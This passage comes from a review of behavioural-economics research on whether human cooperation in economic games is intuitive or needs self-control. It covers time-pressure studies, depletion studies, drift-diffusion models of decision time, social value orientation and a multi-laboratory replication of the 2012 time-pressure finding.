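Later models keep the same games and uniform distribution of costs but change who meets whom and how strategies spread. Mosleh and Rand placed 100 agents in networks where each played only with its neighbours and sometimes copied a successful one. When agents had fewer neighbours, intuitive cooperation took over at lower values of p and agents deliberated less, because cooperators formed clusters and mostly met one another.

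Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, replaced copying with individual learning, so each agent became more likely to repeat actions that had brought it higher payoffs. Agents still switched from defection to intuitive cooperation as repeated games became more common. But having fewer neighbours now made intuitive cooperation harder to establish, and agents were willing to give up about twice as much of their payoff to think. When repeated games were rare, agents cooperated more after thinking than by intuition. The switch to intuitive cooperation therefore seems fairly robust, while the amount of thinking and its effect on cooperation depend on how agents learn.

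*Assortativity in cognition* adds another factor, the tendency of agents that deliberate to meet each other. In its model, intuitive cooperation becomes more common as this tendency grows, even though agents that deliberate cooperate no more than before.

These models show that intuitive cooperation can survive without benefiting anyone in one-shot games, as long as repeated games are common and telling the two apart takes effort. They cannot show that people acquired their habits this way. Bear and Rand built their model after the experiments of 2012 had already suggested the pattern, so its agreement with those experiments is not an independent test.

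The models also rest on strong assumptions. Bear and colleagues acknowledge assuming that there are only two kinds of game, that agents cannot see whether others are thinking, and that thinking never changes what an agent believes about its partner. But a person who stops to think might decide that others are likely to cooperate, and so become more willing to cooperate too. The models do not establish where a cooperative default comes from, because, as Mosleh and Rand point out, the same equations can describe genes that spread through reproduction or habits that spread through imitation.

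## The case that cooperation needs self-control

A rival view holds that people who act on impulse in an economic game keep the money, and that those who give it away have resisted a temptation. Keeping the money brings a reward that is immediate, certain and easy to picture. The reasons for giving it away, such as a stranger's gain, a rule of fairness or a favour that may come back next month, motivate people less at the moment of choice. Martinsson, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2012), in *Reconciling pro-social vs. selfish behavior*, compare people who give to a dieter who turns down a cake.

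Restraining a selfish impulse earns a player nothing in an anonymous one-shot game, so the self-control account must also assume that most people, on reflection, want to do their share. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) contrast this account, in which people have selfish intuitions but cooperative preferences, with the social heuristics hypothesis, in which they have cooperative intuitions but selfish preferences.

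### Patience, foresight and intelligence

Cooperation most clearly needs self-control when one party does a favour now and the other returns it later. Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, asked why animals so rarely trade favours with unrelated partners, although theory suggests that they would gain from it. They argued that the trade demands too much of most animal minds, because an animal has to wait for its return, judge whether the return matches what it gave, remember who owes it what, and resist cheating.

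They put numbers on the waiting. If a reward of size A arrives after a delay D, its present value V is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose an animal can give up one unit now and get three units back later. The trade is worth making only if 3/(1 + kD) is at least 1, which means a delay of no more than 2/k. The estimates of k that Stevens and Hauser report give very different limits.

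| | Impatience (k) | Delay that halves a reward's value | Longest wait worth accepting for three units in return for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 0.67 per second | 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Rats | 0.17 per second | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Humans | 0.014 per month | 6 years | 12 years |

The comparison is rough because the animals were waiting for food and the people for money, but the gap is very large. An experiment with blue jays gives more direct evidence that patience matters for cooperation. Pairs of birds played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food pellets. They cooperated consistently only when the partner copied their last move and the pellets also piled up over several rounds before the birds could eat them. This delay removed the immediate reward for defecting.

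Stevens and Hauser note that among people, too, those who discount future rewards more heavily cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma. That finding is correlational, but Martinsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Knoch and colleagues (2009) that tested for a causal effect of self-control. The researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control, in people who had received money in a trust game. These players still understood that returning a share was fair and good for their reputation, but they kept the money anyway.

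Intelligence could matter for similar reasons, since a player has to work out that defecting now will lose them more later than it gains. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups with higher and lower intelligence scores and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run, especially in games where a quick gain from defecting led to a larger loss later. Sorting people by conscientiousness, a trait closer to self-control, had only a temporary effect. This suggests that seeing the consequences mattered more than general self-discipline.

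None of this contradicts the social heuristics hypothesis. Its defenders can reply that these results concern strategic cooperation, which deliberation may well increase. Intelligence also differs from time spent thinking, since one player may see the value of cooperating within a second and another may miss it after a minute. Evidence against the hypothesis has to come from games in which cooperating brings the player no return.

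### Self-control and giving in one-shot games

Martinsson and colleagues looked for such evidence in a dictator game at two universities in Medellín, Colombia. They gave each student 15,000 pesos to divide between themselves and the Colombian Red Cross. Afterwards the students filled in the Rosenbaum Self-Control Schedule, a questionnaire of 36 statements about how people handle temptation, pain and boring work.

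The researchers expected self-control to help only some people. They reasoned that people resist a temptation only if they notice a conflict, and that one small act of stinginess is easy to excuse but looks more serious as one of many similar choices, because a habit threatens a person's self-image. Before the students decided, some saw a calendar without lines between the dates, meant to make the choice look like part of a series. Others saw a calendar with a grid and the current date shaded, meant to make it look like a single event. A third group saw no calendar.

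Among students who saw the calendar without a grid, each extra point on the self-control scale was associated with an extra 86 pesos for the Red Cross. A student one standard deviation (about 24 points) above the average would give 24% more than an average scorer. There was almost no relationship among students who saw the gridded calendar, and only a weak, non-significant one among those who played the ordinary version of the game, with no calendar. Average donations hardly differed between the three groups (8,691, 7,892 and 8,321 pesos respectively), so drawing attention to the conflict did not make students as a whole detectably more generous.

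Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, in *Strong, Bold, and Kind*, turned the idea into a model and tested it with a public goods game. In the model, a player who notices no conflict gives nothing. A player who does notice one chooses a contribution c to maximise

u(π) − (β/2)(m − c)² − [π(0) − π(c)]/ω

Here π is the player's earnings, u(π) is how much the player values them, and m is the average contribution of the others. The middle term is the discomfort of departing from that average, and β is how strongly the player feels it. The last term is the effort of resisting temptation. It grows with the money the player gives up and shrinks as willpower, ω, increases.

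In their game each contributed point returns 0.4 points to the giver, so it costs 0.6. For a player who values every point equally, the best contribution is

c = m − (0.6/β)(1 + 1/ω)

Suppose the others contribute 10 points on average and β is 0.2. A player with willpower of 1 then contributes 4 points, and one with willpower of 3 gives 6. Even unlimited willpower raises the contribution only to 7, because money still matters to the player. These values of β and ω are invented, but they illustrate how willpower brings a player's contribution closer to what others give without changing what the player wants.

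In the experiment, 144 students in Munich played in groups of four with 20 points each. Kocher and colleagues later asked them how much conflict they had felt while deciding.

| | Above-average self-control | Below-average self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Reported some conflict (108 students) | 8.87 points | 4.62 points |
| Reported no conflict (36 students) | 4.62 points | 7.13 points |

Among students who had felt conflict, those with more self-control gave almost twice as much as those with less. Among the other students, the difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison. Free-riders scored about as high on self-control as other students but reported less conflict, as the model predicts if they never felt an urge to give.

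The model predicts that students who reported no conflict would give nothing, yet those with low self-control gave 7.13 points. The social heuristics hypothesis can easily explain this, since such people may have given out of habit and felt no temptation to overcome. Different measures of conflict also give different results. Kocher and colleagues mention a study by Kieslich and Hilbig (2014) that tracked participants' computer mouse movements and found more signs of conflict among free-riders than among cooperators.

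Kocher and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. In both experiments, students described their self-control after making their choice, and those who had just been generous might have described themselves more favorably. Self-control is also a lasting trait, and neither experiment changed how much anyone deliberated. Martinsson and colleagues accept that people who feel strong sympathy can instead be tempted to be generous. They cite a study in which people avoided Salvation Army collectors, as if they expected to give if asked.

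### Giving after a tiring task

Depletion experiments come closer to a causal test, because the researchers decide who gets tired. In Achtziger, Alos-Ferrer and Wagner's *Money, depletion, and prosociality in the dictator game*, participants made 12 anonymous decisions, and dictators who had first done a task that required self-control gave considerably less than those who had not. Their offers were much lower from the start, and offers fell over time in both groups. Researchers dispute whether dictator giving is a form of pure cooperation, but if it is, this result counts against the social heuristics hypothesis.

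The same team later found what looks like the opposite effect in Wagner, Alós-Ferrer and Achtziger's *The impact of self-control depletion on social preferences in the ultimatum game*, where tired proposers offered their partners more. But the partner in an ultimatum game can reject a low offer, so proposers may offer more out of caution, to protect their own money. Wagner and colleagues also reject the idea that concern for others was the default, because tired dictators had given less.

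Banker (2017), in *Sticky anchor hypothesis*, offers a different explanation for the selfishness of tired dictators. Across several experiments, depleted participants made smaller changes to whatever division of the money they started with. In a standard dictator game the dictator starts with the whole sum, so a person too tired to change much will look greedy. The same inertia would look generous if the recipient started with the money. A low offer after a tiring task may therefore reflect the starting division rather than a selfish impulse. Similarly, Evans and colleagues (2011), whom Martinsson and colleagues cite, found that investors with little self-control in a trust game were more easily swayed by the default.

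Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, tested depletion in an anonymous one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the hypothesis makes its clearest prediction. They used three different tiring tasks, with 1,157 people in all. Cooperation was only 2 percentage points lower after a tiring task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They report a decrease only among participants who had never taken part in such an experiment. That is still a problem for the social heuristics hypothesis, because everyday habits of cooperation should be strongest in newcomers. But an effect found in only one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole sample. In addition, 58% of the people assigned to one of the three tasks dropped out, against 29% of those given an easy version.

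### Less than ten seconds to read and choose

Capraro and Cococcioni's other experiment is a more serious challenge. In the earlier time-pressure studies, participants could read the rules for as long as they liked before the 10 seconds began, so they could have already decided by then. Capraro and Cococcioni put the rules and the decision on one screen and gave one group 10 seconds for both. Another group had to think for at least 30 seconds. The game was again a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but participants could give any part of their money.

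People under this extreme time pressure gave about 11 percentage points less of their money than those who had to wait. The gap was about 14 points among newcomers, although they did not differ reliably from experienced participants. The comparison included people who missed the time limits.

The study excluded anyone who failed questions about the rules, and the rushed group failed more often. That left 355 people under pressure and 482 in the delay group. Capraro and Cococcioni calculated how generous the 127 people missing from the rushed group would have had to be to change the result. If they had given 60% of their money on average, the effect would no longer have been statistically significant. The average in the study was well below 50%, so the two researchers consider this unlikely. Their calculation doesn't address another problem. Anyone who can grasp a game's payoffs within 10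 seconds is probably quick with numbers, and may have had time to work out that keeping the money would earn them more before choosing to keep it.

Capraro and Cococcioni keep part of the social heuristics hypothesis. They argue that people may well have cooperative habits from daily life, but that to use one in an unfamiliar game, a person must first notice that the game resembles daily life, which takes some effort. In their account, the first impulse is therefore selfish, and cooperation appears after a little thought. They add that some people cooperate out of principle, such as the rule to treat others as one would like to be treated, and that applying a principle takes even more thought.

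Evidence on cognitive ability fits that last suggestion. In *Smart or selfish* (2016), Johannes Lohse reported that time pressure reduced cooperation among people with high cognitive ability, and Capraro and Cococcioni cite this finding in support of their argument. Unlike the results of Proto and colleagues, it comes from a one-shot game. If thinking mainly showed people that selfishness earns more, these participants should have cooperated less when they had time to think, but they cooperated more.

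Isler and colleagues tested tighter limits on a much larger sample of 3,653 people, using two versions of a public goods game with the same payoffs. In one version, each of four players had 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. In the other, the pot already held 40 tokens and each player could take out up to 10. The second version seemed the better test of self-control, since players had to resist taking tokens that were already in the pot.

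A 10-second limit made no difference in either version. With a 5-second limit, players in the taking version left fewer tokens in the pot than players who had to wait, but the effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. In the giving version, average contributions were the same under pressure and after a delay, but only 0.8% of rushed players contributed nothing, compared with 4.8% of those who waited. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, although Isler and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis. The tighter limit also reduced average decision times only slightly, from 6.15 to 5.17 seconds.

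### How far the hypothesis can absorb these results

Defenders of the social heuristics hypothesis can explain some of the one-shot evidence. They hold that people learn to cooperate where it benefits them, and cooperation most benefits those patient enough to wait for the return. People with strong self-control may therefore have formed stronger habits of helping, which they bring into the laboratory. On that reading, the Munich students who scored high on self-control gave more out of habit, not because they were resisting temptation during the game. Kocher and colleagues' finding that the link appeared only among students who felt conflict is harder to explain this way, since a habit should work without inner struggle.

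The theory also allows for people who think hard and remain generous. It less easily explains people who become generous because they think, as Lohse's able participants seem to have done, or the lower giving under extreme time pressure. Defenders could accept Capraro and Cococcioni's amendment and place the cooperative habit a few seconds after the first impulse. Cooperation should then rise with a little thought and fall with more. This prediction is riskier than the one either theory makes alone. Testing it would take at least three time limits in the same one-shot game, because two limits could show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on where they were set.

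## The case that fast choices need not be intuitive

Researchers who favor the social heuristics hypothesis and those who favor the self-control account both look for a first impulse that most people share, and both have treated quick decisions as a sign of it. Others argue that people may decide quickly only because the choice is easy or because they misread the game. They also doubt that everyone has the same first impulse.

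Like Evans and Stanovich, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) object in their commentary *Fairness is intuitive* to assuming that a fast choice must be intuitive. According to the review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, they add that the faster of two choices may still be slow enough to involve deliberation.

### How evidence builds up to a choice

The main alternative explanation of decision speed comes from the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for memory and perception and economists now apply to choices about money. In this model, a person decides through a single process, gathering noisy evidence about two options until it favors one strongly enough.

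Suppose a player is deciding whether to give or keep some money. The balance of evidence starts at zero, and positive values favour giving. It moves at an average rate v, which is larger the more strongly the player prefers giving and is negative if the player prefers keeping. Random noise with variance σ² per second pushes it up and down along the way. The player gives when the balance reaches a and keeps when it reaches −a. This leads to two formulas:

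mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/σ²)

probability of giving = 1/(1 + e^(−2av/σ²))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When a preference is strong, tanh is close to 1 and the decision takes about a/v seconds, the time to cover a distance a at speed v. When the preference is weak, the balance wanders and the decision takes longer. With the invented values a = 2 and σ = 1, the model gives these results for a player who prefers giving.

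| Preference for giving | Rate (v) | Mean decision time | Probability of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 1.9 seconds | 98% |
| Weak | 0.1 | 3.9 seconds | 60% |
| None | 0 | 4.0 seconds | 50% |

In this version of the model, a player with a given rate takes equally long on average to reach the threshold for giving or the one for keeping. A difference in average times can still appear when researchers combine data from people with different preferences.

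If half the players in an experiment strongly prefer giving (v = 1) and half weakly prefer keeping (v = −0.1), most of those who give are quick deciders and nearly all of those who keep are slow ones. Decisions to give take 2.5 seconds on average, and decisions to keep take 3.9. If the game changes so that half strongly prefer keeping and half weakly prefer giving, the two averages swap. A researcher who took speed as a sign of intuition would infer a cooperative impulse in the first game and a selfish one in the second, although the players have no first impulse in either game.

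### Why cooperators are faster in one game and defectors in another

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, found this pattern in real decisions. In their first experiment, 25 dictators each made 70 choices between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and one better for the recipient. Selfish choices typically took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. A reader could mistake this difference for evidence of a selfish impulse.

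But participants chose selfishly 64% of the time. The more often someone did so, the faster their selfish choices were compared with their generous ones, and people who chose each option about equally often showed almost no difference in speed. Krajbich and colleagues then estimated how much each person valued the recipient's money and compared choices in which the preferred option was better by the same amount. The difference in speed disappeared.

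Another experiment varied the return on contributions to try to change which choice was faster. In Zurich, 175 students played the four-person public goods game of 2012 with 40 points and three different returns. Givers lost 0.7 points for each point they contributed at the lowest return, but only 0.1 at the highest, where the other players also gained more.

| Return to each member per point contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
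|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in 2012) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Fast players gave less than slow players when giving was unattractive and more when it was attractive. At the original return, the difference was not statistically significant and was the reverse of the one Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported. Krajbich and colleagues attribute the reversal to a small difference in average generosity, since the earlier participants had contributed slightly more than half of their money and the Zurich students slightly less. The results at the other two returns are stronger evidence because the average contributions are well away from half and the differences between fast and slow players are clear.

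Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar conclusion from seven studies. They explain decision times by decision conflict, which means feeling torn between one's own interest and the group's. People who gave a lot or very little decided faster than those who gave an intermediate amount. When the researchers increased conflict, people took longer and gave intermediate amounts more often.

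*Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018) shows the same pattern in data from 1,454 players of one-shot games. Quick players will look generous on average if more people give everything than nothing, and selfish if more people give nothing.

This is a significant concession, because Rand co-wrote the 2012 paper that treated faster giving as a sign of intuitive cooperation. It doesn't extend to experiments that try to change how people think. In the last two studies in the 2015 paper, encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation without changing how torn they felt or how extreme their choices were. Krajbich and colleagues also say that their argument doesn't directly address time-pressure experiments, and that people may still have a general bias towards cooperation.

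The people around a player also affect which choice is easy. In the repeated games studied in *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, people cooperated faster than they defected when those around them cooperated, and defected faster when those around them defected. When they knew nothing about their partners, they cooperated faster. The social heuristics hypothesis would predict this last result, but so would the drift-diffusion model if people expect strangers to cooperate, since that would make cooperating the easier choice.

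### Fast mistakes

A person may also decide quickly because they haven't worked out how the payoffs work. In the standard public goods game, a selfish player earns most by giving nothing, so any mistake that player makes means giving something, which looks like generosity. Someone who picked a contribution at random would give half their money on average.

Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed public goods games in which mistakes can be told apart from generosity. Four players each had $10 and could contribute any whole number of dollars. A selfish player earned most by contributing $3 in one version and $7 in the other. In both versions, the group earned most when everyone contributed $9.

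Suppose a player contributes $4. In the first version, that is $1 more than the selfish optimum. The extra dollar costs the player 25 cents and earns each of the other three players 25 cents, so the contribution may well be generous. In the second version, the selfish optimum is $7. Contributing $3 less than that costs the player and everyone else in the group 75 cents each. Neither a selfish nor a generous player has a reason to do that, so Recalde and colleagues count it as a mistake.

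They first let 160 students in Pittsburgh take as long as they liked, and split them at the median decision time of 41.5 seconds. They then had another 160 students decide either within 35 seconds or only after waiting 35 seconds, in slightly modified games where contributing the full $10 was also a mistake.

| Average contribution | Selfish optimum at $3 | Selfish optimum at $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster half, own pace | $5.54 | $6.08 |
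| Slower half, own pace | $4.56 | $7.05 |
| 35-second limit | $5.85 | $5.55 |
| 35-second wait | $5.43 | $7.38 |

Fast players contributed about the same in both versions, as if they hadn't noticed the change in payoffs, while slow players contributed much more in the second version, where the optimum was higher. Fast players therefore looked more generous than slow ones in the first version and less generous in the second. Among the students who chose their own pace, the faster half made almost three quarters of the mistakes.

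The students then played ten more rounds with changing partners. Contributions fell towards $3 in one version and rose towards $7 in the other. Growing selfishness could explain the fall but not the rise. Across all the experiments with these games, mistakes fell from about 30% of choices in the first decision to 8.5% in the last round.

It is less certain that mistakes explain the original finding. The students had to read their earnings from a large table, which is harder than understanding a pot that doubles. When Recalde and colleagues ran the standard game with 40 people and $8 each, fast players gave $3.41 and slow players $4.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So they did not reproduce the higher giving by fast players that mistakes were supposed to explain. But when a bonus made giving everything the most profitable choice for each player, fast players gave only $2.86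 on average and slow players $6.07.

The Zurich results also differ from these. In Zurich, the faster half gave 14% at the lowest return and 70% at the highest, so fast choices varied with the payoffs more than slow ones did. Krajbich and colleagues had excluded people who misunderstood the game and shown players the main payoffs directly. Mistakes may therefore matter most when a game is hard to understand, as Recalde and colleagues themselves suggest, while strength of preference may matter most when players understand it. Evans and Rand cite a large set of one-shot experiments in which time pressure increased cooperation only among people who understood that keeping the money paid more, the opposite of what one would expect if confusion caused the effect.

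Nielsen, Tyran and Wengström (2013), in *Second Thoughts on Free Riding*, tested whether confusion explained differences in speed among 2,081 Danish adults who played online. Each person stated how much they would contribute for each of 11 possible average contributions by the others. Most were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Free-riders, who gave nothing in any of the 11 cases, took a median of 459 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for conditional cooperators.

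About half of the participants correctly answered all six questions about the payoffs, but only 14% of free-riders were confused. The difference in speed remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had made a mistake, when they controlled for how fast people answered simple survey questions, and when participants took money out of a pot instead of putting it in.

The free-riders' slow decisions are a problem for the simple account in which speed reflects strength of preference. Someone who gives nothing in every case appears to have a clear preference and should decide quickly. By contrast, *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments* (2022) applies the drift-diffusion model to three repeated games and links fast deliberation to behaviour that doesn't depend on what the partner does. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that free-riders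 need time to justify breaking a norm of cooperation. They may also have spent the time working out what paid best, since they scored higher on a cognitive reflection test and had taken longer to read the instructions. Either explanation would fit the social heuristics hypothesis. But participants chose their own pace, at home and with no time limit, so their decision times cannot show that thinking made anyone a free-rider.

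Wording can also change whether a fast choice looks cooperative. Isler and colleagues compared two versions of a public goods game with the same payoffs. Decisions made within 5 seconds were 13.5 percentage points more cooperative when players put tokens into the pot than when they took them out. For decisions that took longer than 10 seconds, the difference was only 1.4 points. One possible reason is that hurried people enter similar numbers in both versions. Entering 7 out of 10 puts 7 tokens into the pot in the first version but leaves only 3 there in the second.

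### No single default

People also differ in how much they care about what others earn. Psychologists call this social value orientation and measure it by asking people to divide money between themselves and someone else. They express the result as an angle, which is close to zero for people who only maximise their own earnings and larger for those who give up money to benefit the other person.

Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016), in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, measured social value orientation in three studies in which 743 people played a one-shot public goods game at their own pace. They classed people with an angle above 22.45 degrees as prosocial and the rest as proself. Across the whole sample, people who took ten times as long to decide contributed on average about 19 percentage points less of their money. But this relationship held only among prosocial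 people, and proself people gave little however long they took.

Mischkowski and Glöckner suggest that prosocial people cooperate by default and that some of them stop cooperating when they think about the game. On the conflict account, the slow prosocial people are instead those who feel more torn. This account also predicts the opposite relationship among selfish people, who should be quick to keep everything and slower when they are tempted to give. Mischkowski and Glöckner did not find this opposite relationship, but Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues did when they pooled eight studies with 5,232 people in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*. Slower decisions went with less cooperation among prosocial people and with more cooperation among individualists, who care mainly about their own earnings. Part of the relationship arose because fast choices were more extreme.

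Selfish people may also choose faster because they have less to work out. *Neuronal correlates of social decision making are influenced by social value orientation* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which selfish participants generally decided faster than prosocial ones. The researchers suggest that a selfish person only has to compare their own payoffs, while a prosocial person also looks at the other person's.

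All these results are correlations between decision times and choices. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, controlled the timing instead. They had 102 people make 200 choices each as dictators, some with a 2-second limit, some after a 10-second wait and the rest at their own pace. In one of them, the selfish option paid the dictator 95 and the recipient 18, while the generous option paid 85 and 21. They estimated each person's concern for equality, β, from the formula

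value of an option = own payoff − β × (own payoff − recipient's payoff)

In this example, the selfish option is worth 95 − 77β and the generous one 85 − 64β. A person should choose the generous option if β is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

Time pressure made people who were generous at their own pace more generous, and those who were selfish more selfish. The forced wait made selfish people less selfish. Generous people became somewhat less generous after waiting, but that change was not statistically significant.

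The basic drift-diffusion model cannot explain this. Researchers usually represent time pressure by moving the thresholds closer together, so a decision requires less evidence. Noise then has more influence, and everyone's choices should move towards 50%. Chen and Krajbich therefore added a starting point that can lie closer to one threshold than to the other, a bias that affects choices more when the thresholds are close together.

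Return to the player with a weak preference for giving (v = 0.1), and suppose that time pressure halves a from 2 to 1.

| Where the evidence starts | Probability of giving, no pressure | Probability of giving, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the middle (0) | 60% | 55% |
| Towards giving (+0.5) | 71% | 79% |

A player who weakly prefers keeping and starts at −0.5 shows the reverse, giving 29% of the time without pressure and 21% under it. Pressure makes the favored choice more likely only if the head start is large relative to the preference. If v is 1 and the start is +0.5, pressure slightly lowers the probability of giving, from 99% to 97%.

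Chen and Krajbich checked this explanation by estimating people's starting points only from choices made at their own pace. Of the 46 people who were more generous under pressure than after a delay, 30 had a starting point closer to the generous option. Of the 56 who were more selfish under pressure, 40 had a starting point closer to the selfish option. Even with only 2 seconds to choose, people decided faster when their preference was stronger, which suggests they were still comparing the payoffs rather than switching to an automatic response.

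A starting point resembles what the social heuristics hypothesis calls a habit, and Chen and Krajbich leave open whether it comes from genes, upbringing or experience. It may also form during the experiment, because someone who has chosen the same kind of option dozens of times can begin to expect it. A player in a one-shot game has no earlier choices to learn from. The experiment also used dictator games, in which expectations about the other player's choice don't matter.

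If the same mechanism operates in cooperation games, the average effect of time pressure will depend on who takes part. Suppose pressure raises cooperation by 10 percentage points among prosocial people and lowers it by 10 among selfish people. Cooperation will then rise by 2 points in a sample that is 60% prosocial and fall by 2 points in one that is 40% prosocial. An average effect close to zero could therefore result from substantial effects in opposite directions.

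### First and second answers

Most time-pressure experiments compare different people, so they cannot show whether a particular person changed their mind. In a two-response experiment, each participant first answers under conditions that leave little room for deliberation, then thinks for as long as they like and answers again.

Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition rather than deliberation determines selfish and prosocial choices*, used this design in seven studies with several economic games. Participants gave their first answer under time pressure while holding information in memory. Whether their final choice was generous or selfish, most participants had already made it in their first answer.

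This counts against the idea that either choice usually requires people to overcome the opposite impulse. If cooperation needed self-control, we would expect most cooperators to have started with a selfish answer, and if selfishness came mainly from calculation, we would expect most people who kept the money to have wanted to give it away at first. The results fit better with the view that people have different first impulses and usually stick to them.

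Deliberation could still have a small average effect. Suppose that 85 out of 100 people make the same choice before and after deliberating, 10 switch from giving to keeping, and 5 switch from keeping to giving. Cooperation would fall by 5 percentage points even though most people didn't change their choice. People may also repeat their first answer because they want to appear consistent, which would make deliberation look less influential than it is.

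When people do switch, their changes are harder to interpret. Recalde and colleagues warn that when researchers let participants revise a quick decision, some will take back an impulsive gift and others will correct a mistake. In the standard public goods game, a selfish player who corrects a mistake also gives less, so researchers can't tell the two kinds of revision apart. They could distinguish them by collecting two answers in a game where a selfish player earns the most by contributing $7. A selfish player who first contributed less than that by mistake would give more the second time.

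## Does time pressure make people cooperate?

The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that people give more in an anonymous one-shot game when a deadline leaves them little time to think, while the self-control account predicts that they give less. If people's first impulses differ, average giving may hardly change. The most direct tests of these predictions use the 10-second limit that Rand, Greene and Nowak introduced in 2012.

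### Early failures to repeat the result

Rand, Greene and Nowak excluded participants who hadn't followed their instructions, which meant anyone in the pressure group who took longer than 10 seconds and anyone in the delay group who didn't wait. Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, challenged this choice. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, report that when Tinghög's team included everyone, neither of the two timing experiments showed a significant difference on its own. The two experiments combined still showed one. Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, puts the combined difference at 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.1 to 10.9.

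Tinghög and colleagues also tried three times to repeat the online experiment and found no effect. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, found none either, in experiments where everyone had 40 US cents. In their first experiment, they told some players what the other three had contributed, and told some that the other three were computers choosing at random. A habit learned from dealing with people should affect choices made with human partners but not with computers. They then copied the original instructions more closely in three further experiments, and in a fourth they tested only people who had never played such a game.

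| Version of the game | Average gift under time pressure (cents) | Average gift after a delay (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Human partners, contributions unknown | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Human partners, contributions known | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Computer partners, contributions unknown | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Computer partners, contributions known | 22.1 | 18.4 |
| Original instructions, typed answer | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Original instructions, slider | 22.7 | 24.6 |
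| Original instructions, slider, players time their own delay | 24.7 | 22.3 |
| Same as the previous version, newcomers only | 19.4 | 21.7 |

Combining the eight comparisons gave a slightly negative effect of time pressure on cooperation that was not statistically significant. Each involved fewer than 100 people, so none is convincing alone. In the first version, people under pressure gave 9% more of their money, but a difference that size among 68 people could easily be due to chance, and the experiments that followed the original instructions did not confirm it.

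The result for newcomers counts against the argument that experience with laboratory games had removed the effect. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester doubt that a single experiment could undo a strong habit built up in daily life. When a reviewer suggested that some participants had lied about being new, the two replied that nobody can refute the hypothesis if researchers believe participants only when the effect appears.

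By 2016 the results differed according to who had run the experiment. Rand reports that his laboratory's studies together showed a positive effect even when he included people who had missed the time limits. Isler and colleagues count 12 studies by unaffiliated groups in Rand's 2016 pooled analysis, none of which found a positive effect.

### Twenty-one laboratories repeat the experiment

In a Registered Replication Report, many laboratories repeat the same experiment using a shared protocol. They register their plans before collecting data, and the journal publishes the results whatever they are. Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen wrote the protocol for replicating the seventh study of 2012, the laboratory experiment with students from the Boston area. Rand supplied the original materials and vetted the protocol. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries completed the replication, with 3,596 participants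 aged 18 to 34.

Participants came to the laboratory in groups, usually of at least 12, so that they could see other people taking part but couldn't tell who their three partners were. Each had $4, or a similar amount in local currency, for a public goods game in which contributions doubled. They read that a player loses money by contributing, then chose their contribution with a slider on the next screen. The pressure group had to decide in less than 10 seconds, while a clock counted down to zero, though people could still submit an answer after the countdown ended. The delay group had to think for at least 10 seconds, while a clock counted up. The laboratories added the clocks, which the original experiment didn't have, at Rand's suggestion.

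In the pressure group, 65.9% of participants took longer than 10 seconds, while only 7.5% of the delay group failed to wait. The researchers had already chosen an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone, as their main test. They had also planned to analyze only those who complied if more than 10% of people broke the time limits.

| Difference in contributions, pressure minus delay | Original study of 2012 | 21 laboratories |
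|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who obeyed the time limits | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

When all participants are included, the confidence interval for the 21 laboratories runs from −2.60 to 1.86 points. The same analysis of the much smaller original study gives an interval from −1.84 to 19.00 points, so even the original result was compatible with no effect. Individual laboratories found differences between −9.36 and 7.87 points, about as much variation as chance alone would produce.

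Bouwmeester and colleagues also checked whether the effect appeared among the people for whom the social heuristics hypothesis most strongly predicts it. It did not appear when they excluded people with experience of similar studies (−2.19 points) or people who had misunderstood the payoffs (−0.64 points). People who trusted others more didn't respond more to the deadline either. When the researchers excluded experienced people, those who misunderstood the payoffs and those who broke the time limits, a gap of 12.34 points appeared among the 792 who remained, but of these exclusions only the one for timing produced a positive effect.

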